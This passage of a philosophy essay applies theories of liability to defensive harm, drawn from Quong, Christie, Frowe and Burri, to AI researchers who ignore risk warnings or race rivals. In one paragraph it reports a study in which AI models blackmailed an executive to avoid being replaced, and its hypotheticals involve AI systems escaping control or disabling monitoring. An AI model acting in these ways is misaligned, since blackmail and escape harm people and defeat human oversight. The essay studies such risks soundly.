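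Quong can answer Clark by appealing to the idea behind "as if". He thinks a person becomes liable by giving others less concern and respect than they are due, and it is hard to accuse the researcher of that. She looked for dangers, gave everyone's interests full weight and went ahead only because the risk appeared extremely small. That her system later killed people shows that she was wrong about the system, not that she valued anyone too little. This reply would not work for a researcher who had no evidence of danger because she hadn't looked.

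Clark could respond that Resident also showed the twin as much respect as his evidence allowed. Quong would say that Resident deliberately used a knife on a person, which he could justify only if that person had lost the normal protection against being stabbed. He would add that the researcher's justification did not depend on anyone having lost their protection against harm. Some readers will find this distinction too slight to decide who is liable. But if Quong gave up the distinction, he could stop holding Resident liable and keep his reasons for thinking that the researcher is not liable.

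## The reckless driver, and researchers who ignore strong warnings

Quong's book also describes a reckless driver. He wants to get to the cinema, so he drives much too fast and endangers a pedestrian. In a passage Christie quotes, Quong says that speeding like this is impermissible on the driver's evidence because it imposes an unacceptable risk on people who are not liable to bear it. It could be permissible only if the pedestrian were liable to the harm. Quong concludes that the driver is liable if his speeding turns out to threaten a pedestrian who is not liable.

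Hardly anyone disputes this verdict. The driver is to blame for the threat, so he is liable on the culpability account, and he is also liable on the moral responsibility and causal accounts. Critics instead dispute Quong's explanation, which relies on the fourth step of the procedure.

An AI researcher resembles this driver if her evidence indicates that her system could do great harm, the expected benefits don't justify the risk, and she builds it anyway. Like the driver, she becomes liable only if a threat results. If the system turns out to be harmless and never appears to threaten anyone, she has acted wrongly but hasn't forfeited any rights. A colleague who was no more reckless may be liable because his system escaped. Quong accepts that luck can affect liability in this way.

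### Sincere belief and pressure

If the researcher has read the warnings and sincerely believes her system is safe, her act is belief-relative permissible, but on Quong's account that doesn't exempt her from liability. Pedestrians can demand that a driver keep to a reasonable speed, and they have the same complaint against a speeding driver who believes he is too skillful to hit anyone. The researcher's sincerity may be a reason to judge her character less harshly.

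A researcher who is certain that she is helping humanity is harder to classify on the culpability account. Quong describes that account as covering people who act recklessly or negligently as well as those who intend harm. But Christie, who defends it against Quong, suggests at one point that it could define culpability as knowingly doing what you believe is wrong. On that definition, the researcher is not culpable, however weak her reasons. Christie could argue that she is culpable for an earlier failure, if she once knew that she ought to check her reasoning and didn't. But some enthusiasts may never have known this. If we think they can still be liable, that favors a standard based on evidence.

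Pressure may also excuse someone from blame without changing the evidence he has. In one of Quong's cases, terrorists kidnap Albert's son and threaten to torture and kill him unless Albert kills ten innocent officials. Quong thinks Albert is clearly liable to defensive harm even if we cannot blame him for obeying. Christie doubts that Albert is blameless. He adds that people who would have done the same may lack the standing to blame Albert, even if he is blameworthy. He also points out that criminal law usually does not accept duress as a defense to murder.

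Few AI researchers face anything so terrible, but an engineer whose visa depends on her job might approve a release despite having strong evidence that it is dangerous. We may sympathize with her and blame her managers more. But if Albert is liable despite the threat to his son, the threat to her visa cannot exempt her.

### The warnings available in 2026

A researcher's test results are usually her best evidence about her own system, but she also has evidence from outside her laboratory, and some of it is worrying.

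The most detailed recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause harm, at five levels of severity, by late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. If organizations and governments carried on as before without adding safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure reported for the five most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and the ability to spread themselves. With practical precautions, the experts still put that risk above 10%, and they put none of the 24 below 5%.

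"Catastrophe" here includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. That loss is less than 1% of what COVID-19 cost the United States, on the estimate mentioned earlier, so an expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack and no deaths could give a high figure. Saeri and colleagues caution that the results summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. For extinction, they cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance that AI will kill everyone this century at roughly 3%.

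Other warnings come from inside the industry. In 2023, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Such statements are some evidence of danger, because company leaders know their products well and have commercial reasons to call them safe. They also make it hard for a senior employee to claim that nobody warned her.

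Tests of existing models provide a more specific warning. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, and some of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Instructions not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not eliminate it. Anthropic designed these fictional scenarios to leave the models few other ways of reaching their goals, but a researcher training a similar model still cannot assume that hers would never behave like this.

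None of this shows that a particular training run is dangerous. The 2023 statement gives no probability, and its signatories may disagree about the size of the risk. The survey is about what the whole world might do with AI in five years, and much of the danger may come from people misusing models that already exist. But a researcher can use the survey's figure as a starting point. If the whole 21.5% came from fifty equally dangerous and independent training runs, each would carry a risk of about 0.5%, nearly 500 times Frowe's figure for a drive to the cinema. Even if the experts' figure were a hundred times too high, each run would carry about four times the risk of the drive, and the harm could be vastly greater.

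A researcher may have evidence that her own run is much safer than that, for the reasons discussed with the rigged phone. If she has none, she cannot just assume her run is an exception.

### When experts disagree

Researchers who reject the warnings can often name distinguished colleagues who also reject them. Since Quong asks what a person's evidence supports, we need to know what it supports when experts disagree.

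Suppose half the experts a researcher has reason to trust put the chance that her run will cause a disaster at 1 in 10 million, and the other half put it at 5%. If she cannot tell who is right and takes a simple average, she gets about 2.5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric average of the odds, which gives very low estimates much more influence. It comes to about 1 in 14,000, still seven times the risk of the drive. If she instead took an arithmetic average weighted by her confidence in each group, she would have to be about 99.98% sure that the pessimists were wrong to get down to the risk of the drive.

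So the disagreement itself can make it impermissible to go ahead, even if the optimists are just as likely to be right. The researcher is choosing for everyone the system might harm, and they have not agreed to rely on her judgment. This makes her choice different from taking a side when experts disagree about history or art, though she may feel just as entitled to choose the view she finds more convincing.

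This argument would forbid too much if every critic's warning counted equally. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider, some people warned that it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, and the Earth was still there. This evidence made the critics' theory very hard to believe, so the physicists didn't have to persuade them. AI researchers have no such natural record of systems more capable than the ones they have built.

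A researcher may still have evidence that her critics lack. For example, they may fear that her model can copy itself to other computers, when she has found that it can't. She could then give their warnings less weight, but she should consider whether her results would change their minds. If she can safely show them the results and won't, she has less reason to be confident that the results would persuade them.

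She should also be careful about treating her colleagues' agreement as evidence. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to take jobs building it, and those who come to think so later may resign. Hiring and departures may therefore explain why nearly everyone at a laboratory is optimistic, which makes their consensus weaker evidence than the same consensus among people who joined for reasons unrelated to their views on the danger.

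A similar problem arises when several companies decide independently. Suppose ten companies could each build a system that is too dangerous, and each has a separate 10% chance of mistakenly concluding that it is safe enough. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A researcher who learns that competent rivals considered the same project and declined it should suspect that she made the mistake. She learns less from their decisions if they had commercial reasons to decline.

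Experts may also disagree about the benefits. If half of them expect a run to produce important medicines and half expect it to produce none, the researcher cannot count the medicines in full while discounting the danger. If the optimists are right, people may die because of the delay, and she should count those deaths too. But she can often reduce the uncertainty about the danger by waiting and testing, whereas a disaster might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

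### Choosing not to look

Some people have little evidence of danger because they have avoided finding it. In a case Christie describes, Albert is standing by a switch as a runaway trolley heads toward five people. If he looked carefully down the track, he would see an obstacle that will stop the trolley before it reaches them. He doesn't look, wrongly concludes that the five are about to die, and sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills Betty. Christie counts the obstacle as part of Albert's available evidence even though he never saw it, so turning the trolley is impermissible on that evidence.

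Quong can agree, since *The Morality of Defensive Force* ties our rights to the evidence we can reasonably expect others to have. Looking down a track takes a moment, and Betty's life depends on it. Similarly, suppose a researcher is about to start a $500 million training run, and a $50,000 test would show whether the previous model can disable its monitoring software. People can reasonably demand that she run the test. If she skips it and it would have revealed the danger, she cannot defend herself by saying she never saw the result.

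In many cases we don't need to count evidence that the researcher never saw. Someone who avoids a test usually has a reason to think it might go badly, and that reason is itself evidence. A good result might have cut the chance that her model is dangerous from 1% to 0.1%, as in the earlier example, but if she skips the test, the chance stays at 1%. Going ahead at 1% may be impermissible on the evidence she already has, whatever the test would have found.

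Someone who made sure she would never become suspicious is harder to judge. An executive might tell her staff in January to stop sending her safety results, then in June approve a release that looks harmless from everything she has read. Writers on blame call the January decision a "benighting act" because it kept her ignorant. If we considered only the evidence she had in June, she would escape liability by having avoided the rest in advance. Quong can avoid this result by asking what evidence people could reasonably expect an executive to have in June, which includes the results she told her staff not to send.

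That answer leaves it unclear how to treat someone who skips a check that would have found nothing. Suppose a driver skips the annual inspection of his brakes. They would have passed, but a hidden crack makes them fail, and his car heads for a pedestrian. He looks like the careful driver if we count the evidence he should have had, since it would have supported driving, but he looks reckless if we count only the evidence he did have, since he drove an unchecked car. The same question arises about a researcher who skips a safety test that her model would have passed.

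The second answer seems better when only the check would have made the risk acceptable. People could demand that the researcher not go ahead until she had evidence of safety, and she went ahead without it. But the first answer has some appeal, because the missing check made no difference to the threat. Quong's remarks about evidence do not obviously settle which answer is right.

People also can't demand endless investigation. If a further test would take months and have almost no chance of changing a sensible decision, a researcher who skips it isn't avoiding the evidence, just as Albert would not have had to walk the length of the track.

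### The drive to the hospital

Even if the researcher acted impermissibly on her evidence, Quong still has to explain why that makes her liable. He says an act like hers could be permissible only if the people it endangers lacked rights against the harm. Christie argues this is false.

We can illustrate his objection by changing the reason for the reckless drive. Suppose the man drives at the same speed down the same street, but is rushing a dying patient to hospital. This may be permissible if the danger to pedestrians is not too great, even though none of them has forfeited or waived any rights. So the pedestrians need not lack rights for driving this fast to be permissible.

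Quong could deny that the pedestrians keep a right in the hospital case. On his view, what we can demand of others depends partly on how important their activity is, so perhaps nobody has a right that people avoid speeding to save a life. "Only if" would then be true, because the pedestrians would lack a right against such a drive whenever it was permissible. But this reply won't work for every case, because Quong also accepts lesser-evil justifications, which can make an act permissible even though it infringes someone's right.

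This is why Christie uses the trolley. If five people really had been in danger, Albert might have had a lesser-evil justification for killing Betty, even though she would have kept her right not to be killed. If he had had evidence that turning the trolley would save the five without seriously hurting her, he would have been required to turn it. Christie varies Albert's beliefs while keeping the facts and the evidence the same. In one version Albert carelessly believes that Betty is liable, and in another he simply hates her. Christie thinks that Albert is liable in every version and that Quong cannot explain why.

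Quong presents his claim as one about "paradigmatic cases" of liability, so he might answer that these cases are unusual. Christie replies that Quong would then need to explain which cases are paradigmatic and what to say about the rest. Uwe Steinhoff independently made a similar objection in a 2021 online discussion of Quong's book.

A better answer is to limit which facts we may change. For impermissible acts, we could run the removal test in reverse, adding only evidence that the endangered people lack the relevant right. The simplest case is one where they have waived it. Suppose the reckless driver is still speeding to the cinema, but on a closed road where the only pedestrians are stunt performers who have agreed to the risk. His speeding no longer wrongs them. We may not add a dying patient, because that changes the purpose of the drive without changing the pedestrians' rights.

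Christie thinks that once Quong permits some changes to the background story, any line between those and the changes he rules out will be arbitrary. This line doesn't seem arbitrary, because if we want to know whether an act is wrong because of the pedestrians' rights, it makes sense to vary their rights and hold everything else fixed. Drawing the line here also gives the verdict Christie wants about Albert. If Betty had validly agreed to take the risk, she would have had no complaint about the trolley, so Albert is liable whether he was careless or acted out of hatred.

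The limit needs one refinement, because an act can be wrong for several reasons. The reckless driver might also have promised to stay at home with his daughter. His trip would then be impermissible even if every pedestrian had agreed to the risk, but he shouldn't escape liability because he broke a promise. Similarly, training an AI system that might kill everyone could be wrong even if all living people had consented, because future generations might never exist. So the question should be whether consent would remove the endangered people's own objection, not whether it would make the act permissible overall.

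With that refinement, the researcher who ignores strong warnings is liable if her system threatens people. She has no evidence that they agreed to the risk or lost their right against it, and if either were true, they would no longer have an objection of their own to the training run. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose risk is impermissible because she has no fair way to share its burdens.

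### Acting wrongly, and wronging someone

After these repairs, the fourth step amounts to asking whether, judged by the evidence she had, the researcher breached a duty she owed to the people she endangered. Saying that she acted as if they lacked rights may not tell us anything more.

Other philosophers base liability directly on the breach. Strawser (2023) argues in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution* that a person is liable only if she has violated the norms that apply to her given her evidence. The reckless driver and the researcher have both violated such norms, but Resident, who attacked the innocent twin on excellent evidence, has not.

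Burri (2025), in *Respect for Rights and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that a central purpose of rights is to specify what steps other people must take to avoid harming us. To do this, rights must guide people who don't know all the facts, so they must include requirements about how to deliberate and act with limited knowledge. In her view, the duties that come with rights are therefore entirely subjective, although the rights protect us against harm in the objective sense. Someone who breaches these duties disrespects our rights, and this disrespect is what makes them liable.

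Her view fits the case of someone who refuses to look at the risks. If your right not to be harmed includes a demand that I deliberate properly before endangering you, I can disrespect that right by ignoring a warning or by telling my staff not to report their results. Her view also suggests that a researcher who skipped a check failed to take a step she owed to other people, even if the check would have found nothing and so would not have saved them.

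Both views give a person more control over her liability than Quong's does. As Christie notes in defense of the culpability account, people may reasonably want to know that they will keep their rights if they act permissibly on justified beliefs. Quong's account cannot give them that assurance, because Resident acted as well as his evidence allowed and still lost his rights. If liability requires a breach, a researcher can avoid it by investigating properly and acting on what she finds. The drawback is that the Duped Soldiers are not liable either.

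The language of rights is still useful, because people can act wrongly without wronging the person they endanger. Suppose a researcher has excellent evidence that her training run is safe, but she trains the model on stolen books. The theft makes the run impermissible. If the run then goes wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen, it would be strange to say that she is liable to the people it threatens because she stole from novelists. The threatened people's consent to the danger would not have made the theft permissible, and on her evidence they had no objection of their own.

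Burri can draw the same distinction, since she asks whether the researcher disrespected the rights of the people in danger. She doesn't have to add that the researcher treated them as if they had no rights. That addition matters for Resident, whom Quong wants to hold liable even though he breached no duty on his evidence. A reader who rejects Quong's verdict on Resident can therefore still accept that the researcher who ignores strong warnings is liable.

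The two views may differ about how much harm she is liable to. Burri thinks this depends on what defenders reasonably perceive to be necessary and proportionate, given the disrespectful conduct. Suppose a company has ignored warnings and hidden its test results, and its system begins attacking hospitals. Engineers trying to stop it reasonably conclude that they must destroy an entire data center, although the hidden results would have shown that disconnecting one building was enough. On Burri's view, the researchers responsible may be liable to the larger loss. This seems fair if they hid the results themselves. It is harder to accept for a researcher who ignored the warnings but had argued for publishing everything.

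## The mistaken trolley switch, and developers who accept a risk to prevent a worse one

The reckless driver has no good reason to speed. Some AI developers accept that their work is dangerous but think they have a good reason to continue, because stopping would leave the field to somebody worse. The closest case in the philosophical literature is that of a man who diverts a runaway trolley on evidence that turns out to be misleading.

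Suppose Albert sees a trolley heading for five people who appear to be trapped. He can save them only by sending it onto a side track, where it will kill Betty, so he pulls the switch. In fact the five are not trapped and were never in danger.

Albert threatens Betty's right not to be killed, which meets Quong's second condition for liability, but his case doesn't meet the first. His evidence gave him a lesser-evil justification, and none of it suggested that Betty had lost a right, so the removal test leaves that justification intact. Albert is therefore not liable. Resident, who attacked the innocent twin, is no more to blame than Albert and also threatens an innocent person, yet Quong holds him liable.

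Albert would not have been permitted to turn the trolley to save one person, or to save five people from broken legs. This shows that he took Betty's right into account. Resident did not need to be saving several people, because a person may kill a murderer to save a single life.

Quong's verdict on Albert depends on how we describe Betty's right. If the idea that rights have built-in exceptions also covers lesser evils, Betty has a right not to be killed *unless this is necessary to save many others*. The exception doesn't apply, because the five are safe. But Albert's evidence indicated that it did, and that she therefore lacked the right on this occasion. He would then fail the removal test, as Resident does.

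To avoid this result, Quong must say that Betty's right would have survived even if the five had been in danger. That may seem to conflict with his view that rights are reasonable demands, since it isn't obvious that Betty can reasonably demand that Albert let five people die. He could answer that such demands hold between individuals. None of the five would lose more than Betty, so none could demand that she die in his place, and only their number outweighs her right.

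### When Albert hates Betty

Christie objects that this exemption also covers Albert, the agent in Christie's case Murder by Trolley 2. The five again appear to be trapped, but Albert ignores the evidence that he could save them and turns the trolley because he hates Betty and wants her dead.

The table compares this case with the well-meaning version and with two of Christie's cases from the previous section, in which Albert would have seen an obstacle protecting the five if he had looked. In every row, the five are safe and Betty is innocent.

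| What Albert's evidence indicates | Why he turns the trolley | Moral-status account | Culpability account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five are safe | He carelessly thinks they will die | Liable only if Quong can repair the fourth step | Liable |
| The five are safe | He hates Betty | Liable only if Quong can repair the fourth step | Liable |
| The five will die | He hates Betty | Not liable | Liable |
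| The five will die | He wants to save them | Not liable | Not liable |

Christie thinks Albert is doubly culpable in Murder by Trolley 2, because he ignores the evidence and also does something he believes is wrong. But on Quong's account, Albert escapes liability because of evidence he ignored.

Quong can defend this by pointing out that if the five really had been in danger, nobody should have stopped Albert from turning the trolley, however much he hated Betty. So a murderous motive does not always give other people a reason to intervene. Betty can demand that people not send trolleys toward her without strong evidence that many lives depend on it, and Albert met that standard by accident.

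But a passer-by might know that the five are safe and be able to save Betty only by killing Albert. If Albert means well, the passer-by seems to face a terrible choice between two innocent people. If Albert is trying to murder Betty, few of us would hesitate to kill him to save her. Albert has the same evidence either way, so Quong cannot explain why Albert's motive changes our judgment. Quong could add attempted murder as a separate ground of liability, but he would have to give up his view that our rights do not concern what other people intend.

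### The well-meaning mistake

Clark thinks the account fails even when Albert means well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark objects that it rules out liability for anyone who mistakenly believes she has a lesser-evil justification, since she can believe this and still recognize the victim's right.

One can test the objection by changing Albert's evidence. Suppose a forged police message convinces him that Betty is steering the trolley at the five by remote control, and he turns it toward her to stop her. His permission now depends on evidence that she has forfeited her right, so he is liable, whereas without the message he is not. In both versions he makes a blameless mistake while trying to save the same five people, and Betty is equally innocent.

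Quong's gambling rationale for Resident cannot distinguish these versions, because Albert risks Betty's life on a false premise in both. So the distinction depends on the special wrong of treating her as if she had no right, which may seem minor to Betty compared with being killed.

The best reply to Clark's objection is that harming Albert can be permissible even if he isn't liable. Quong allows Betty to defend herself anyway, and a passer-by may break Albert's arm to save her because that is the lesser evil. The account is hard to accept mainly when the passer-by must choose between similar harms to Albert and Betty. This reply weakens Clark's objection, but it doesn't explain why the police message should matter so much in those cases.

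### The argument from dangerous rivals

Developers have published their own reasons for continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

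In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that by building carefully and setting an example, Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

OpenAI's leaders put more weight on benefits and competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

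Some of these statements are closer to the careful driver's defense than to a lesser-evil justification. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe safe AI was possible. The lesser-evil justification matters for a developer whose evidence does not support such a low estimate. Public essays only summarize what a company knows, so they are not enough to determine whether any particular person would be liable.

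Critics point out that the argument suits the people who make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei describes and is preparing to sell shares to the public. On Quong's account, a developer who cared only about money would still not be liable if her evidence supported the lesser-evil claim, just as Albert's hatred makes no difference in Murder by Trolley 2. Christie would consider the developer liable if she believed she was acting wrongly. On either view, her financial interest is a reason to check her evidence carefully, because she profits from concluding that she must continue.

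### How much worse the alternative has to be

Like the engineer at the trolley switch, a developer must prevent substantially more harm than she causes, so making the world slightly safer isn't enough.

Suppose rival companies will create a 10% chance of catastrophe if a certain developer stays out. If she builds, her own systems will carry a 3% chance, but her example will make her rivals more careful and reduce their risk to 6%. If the risks are independent, the total will be 1 − (0.97 × 0.94), or about 8.8%. In this invented example, she makes everyone safer but could still lack a lesser-evil justification. She adds 3 percentage points of risk to remove 4, which is like turning a trolley away from four people and toward three. To match the five-to-one ratio in the trolley case, her own risk could be no more than 0.8%.

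The same test applies to forgone benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so delay might lead to many deaths. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 10 million. If developers could use the year to reduce the chance of killing all 8.2 billion people by 1 percentage point, they would prevent 82 million expected deaths, and hurrying would be the greater evil. If the year would reduce the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would prevent 820,000 expected deaths, and hurrying would save about twelve times as many lives as it would be expected to take. So a developer who cites medical benefits to justify hurrying needs evidence of how much a delay would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could reduce it greatly.

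She also needs evidence about how bad her rivals' success would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he calls the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, given everything else that makes countries powerful. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of that, he asks why we should assume the United States would still control it. A developer who counts loss of control as a danger of her rivals' systems must therefore also count it as a danger of her own.

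### The people endangered and the people protected

In the trolley case, Betty dies for the sake of other people, but in a worldwide AI catastrophe, the people the developer endangers are also the people she hopes to protect. In the example with a total risk of 8.8%, each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe falls from 10% to 8.8%. Nobody has to accept a greater danger for somebody else's benefit, so perhaps the developer doesn't need to prevent much more harm than she risks causing.

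This is a good argument, but it causes her trouble on Quong's account. If she says that everyone would agree to the trade, she may be relying on evidence that people have waived their rights. She would then resemble the developer with the forged hospital authorization, who is liable if the consent isn't real. Some people would probably refuse, as patients sometimes refuse treatments that would help them. She is safer from liability if she admits that people keep their rights and argues that the reduction in risk outweighs them. But then she seems to face the requirement of a substantial disparity again, at least for those who refuse.

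The argument is also weaker when the danger she wants to prevent is political. If an authoritarian government gained a decisive lead in AI, some countries would lose far more than others. A family in a country with little to fear from that government would get less protection from her work, but would be just as exposed if her system escaped. Patients waiting for a cure likewise have more to gain than healthy people. In these cases the developer imposes a risk on some people largely for the sake of others, as Albert does.

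### Whether building reduces the total risk

Amodei expects Anthropic to lower the total risk mainly through what he calls a "Race to the Top", and does not claim that it must build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. Other companies can also use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because Anthropic has more of this influence when it leads, but leading also accelerates the field.

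Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate. A faster race could easily reverse the earlier result. If competition left the rivals' risk at 9% rather than 6%, building would raise the total risk from 10% to about 11.7%.

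Mowshowitz also points out that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. So a developer has to justify leading the industry separately from being in it. If second place would give her most of the influence with much less acceleration, she cannot use the benefits of that influence to justify the extra risk of leading. Similarly, Albert could not justify killing Betty to save five people if he could stop the trolley with a brake.

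A developer might also be partly responsible for the danger she cites. Suppose Albert had recklessly set the trolley rolling. Turning it might then be his best option, but he could already be liable for starting it. A developer who helped start a race by ignoring strong warnings is in a similar position, even if leaving now would make things worse. This objection doesn't apply if her earlier work was permissible on the evidence she had then.

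There is also reason for caution when several companies use the same argument. If two rivals each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong. A developer who learns that her rival sees her as the danger should become less confident that she is the more careful one, unless she has evidence that would convince an outsider.

### If the rivals would stop too

Everything so far takes the rivals' behavior as given. If they would stop as part of an agreement, the developer would have a much less dangerous way to prevent the harm, and building would no longer be the lesser evil.

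No company can bring about an agreement by itself, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. But a developer can offer to stop or slow down if the others do. She loses little by offering if they refuse, so people can reasonably demand that she do it. Altman and Brockman's proposal is a partial step toward such an offer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They describe this as a commitment that every frontier company should be willing to make. When companies make such offers publicly, each has less reason to assume that the others will continue whatever it does.

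Companies may still disagree about how much they would have to slow down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

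This order fits a lesser-evil justification because it tries the less dangerous option first. The main objection is that China might catch up during the pause. But Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. If so, the existence of rivals might justify staying in the race, but not going faster than necessary to avoid losing it.

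A developer acting alone may gain only a little time. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that keeping to the shorter one throughout would delay it by about two weeks. Such estimates make it easier to believe a developer who says she cannot solve the problem by herself, but they also make it more important for her to support rules that would bind everyone.

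### The knowing developer and the careless one

Suppose a developer passes all these tests. She knows that her system carries a 3% chance of catastrophe. But she has excellent evidence that her work will reduce the risk from rivals from 20% to 5%, that nothing less dangerous would do this, and that the rivals have refused every offer to stop. The total risk will fall from 20% to about 7.9%, and she removes five times as much risk as she adds.

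A second developer wants a larger market share. His evidence supports a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, but he has carelessly convinced himself that the chance is 1 in 10 million. If his system escapes and threatens people, he is liable on Quong's account, provided that the repair to the fourth step works. The first developer is not liable if her system does the same, though she knowingly took a risk six times as large. She would not be liable even if her evidence about the rivals was misleading and they were never going to build anything.

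Part of this result is less strange than it looks, because the size of a risk doesn't settle whether someone may impose it. The engineer in the original trolley case is certain to kill someone, while a reckless driver will probably hurt nobody, yet many people think that only the engineer acts permissibly. The careless developer's victims could have demanded that he stop, and his only reason to refuse was profit.

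His carelessness doesn't make the difference either, because he too would escape liability if he had the first developer's evidence about rivals and ignored it. He would then be in the same position as the Albert who hates Betty, and people who think this Albert is liable should think the developer is too.

It remains hard to accept that the first developer loses none of her rights if her evidence proves false, when Resident loses some of his for an equally honest mistake. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, offers a middle position, with a formula for the kind of graded liability he assigns to Resident. He considers people whose evidence justifies their mistaken belief that they are permitted to impose a significant risk. The well-meaning Albert and this developer are both such people. On his view, such a person is liable only to a harm equal to the harm she risks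 causing multiplied by her degree of responsibility.

This would let Betty or a passer-by treat Albert as partly liable without equating him with a murderer. But the formula is hard to apply to a developer who endangers billions of people. If we add up the harm to all of them, even a tiny degree of responsibility gives a total greater than any harm one person could suffer, and the difference between the two developers disappears. To preserve that difference, Bazargan would have to limit how far harms to different people add up.

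## The voter and the Red Cross doctor, and what liability would permit

The developers discussed so far run the project that goes wrong. Most people who work on AI contribute something smaller, such as a paper, a dataset or a faster chip, and others decide what to do with it. Quong uses two cases about people in a similar position to argue against the moral responsibility account.

Suppose you vote for a political party, foreseeing a very small chance that your vote will help to elect it and that it will then do serious wrong. Suppose also that a Red Cross doctor saves a wounded soldier, knowing that he may go back to the war and kill someone unjustly. If the worst happens in both cases, the moral responsibility account seems to make you and the doctor liable, because each of you chose to do something that foreseeably risked unjust harm, and the harm came about. Quong finds this very hard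 to believe. He thinks McMahan and Otsuka could avoid this conclusion only by making implausible claims about remote causes and degrees of responsibility.

On Quong's own account, neither the voter nor the army doctor is liable. Voting and treating the wounded are permissible even when everyone's rights count in full, and neither person relied on evidence that somebody lacked a right. Some voters would be liable, though. If a party promises to drive a minority out of the country and its opponents are harmless, voting for it is impermissible on the evidence any voter has. Quong would have to treat that voter more like the reckless driver.

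Frowe answers that taking a risk isn't enough to make someone liable on the moral responsibility account. A person becomes liable only when the risk she took will otherwise result in unjust harm and proportionate force against her would prevent that harm. When the government you elected sends soldiers into a village, hurting you won't stop them, so you are not liable. Frowe adds that Quong presumably needs the same distinction. He thinks Pedestrian may kill the careful driver to avoid being run over, but surely not to stop her from setting out for the cinema.

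This exempts nearly all real voters and doctors from liability, but it makes their rights depend on whether harming them happens to avert a threat. Suppose the soldier is about to shoot a prisoner, who can survive only by pulling the doctor into the line of fire. Harming the doctor would now avert a threat that she helped to create, and most of us still think she has lost no rights. Frowe could exempt the doctor by extending her suggestion that paramedics are special because the rest of us have appointed them, but this would not exempt the voter, whom nobody appointed.

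### One early contribution among thousands

Suppose a researcher publishes a method that makes large AI models cheaper to train. Thousands of people build on it. Years later, a company uses a later version of the method in a system that escapes and starts disabling hospitals. When she published, she knew there was a slim chance of something like this.

On Quong's account she, like the voter, is not liable, provided that publishing was permissible on her evidence with everyone's rights counted in full. If she had strong warnings, she is in the same position as the researchers who ignore them. On Frowe's version of the moral responsibility account she isn't liable either, because the method is already public and nothing anyone did to her would change that.

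The two accounts give different answers if she can still help. Suppose she knows of a flaw that would let engineers shut the system down, but she would lose everything she owns by revealing it. Frowe could hold her liable to that loss, since revealing the flaw would avert a harm she knowingly risked. Quong would say that she owes the people in the hospitals only what anyone with the same knowledge would owe them.

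It is doubtful that she escapes liability simply because her contribution was so small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case called Bathtub, in which a man wants to drown his victim and offers $20 to anyone who helps. He holds the victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in one liter of water, and 100 liters are enough to kill. No helper makes any difference, since 109 liters would also kill, and eleven would have to refuse before there was too little water. Yet it seems plausible that the victim may kill at least one helper if he must to escape.

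Philosophers disagree about how far this generalizes. Some hold that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed, while others doubt that causal contributions come in degrees.

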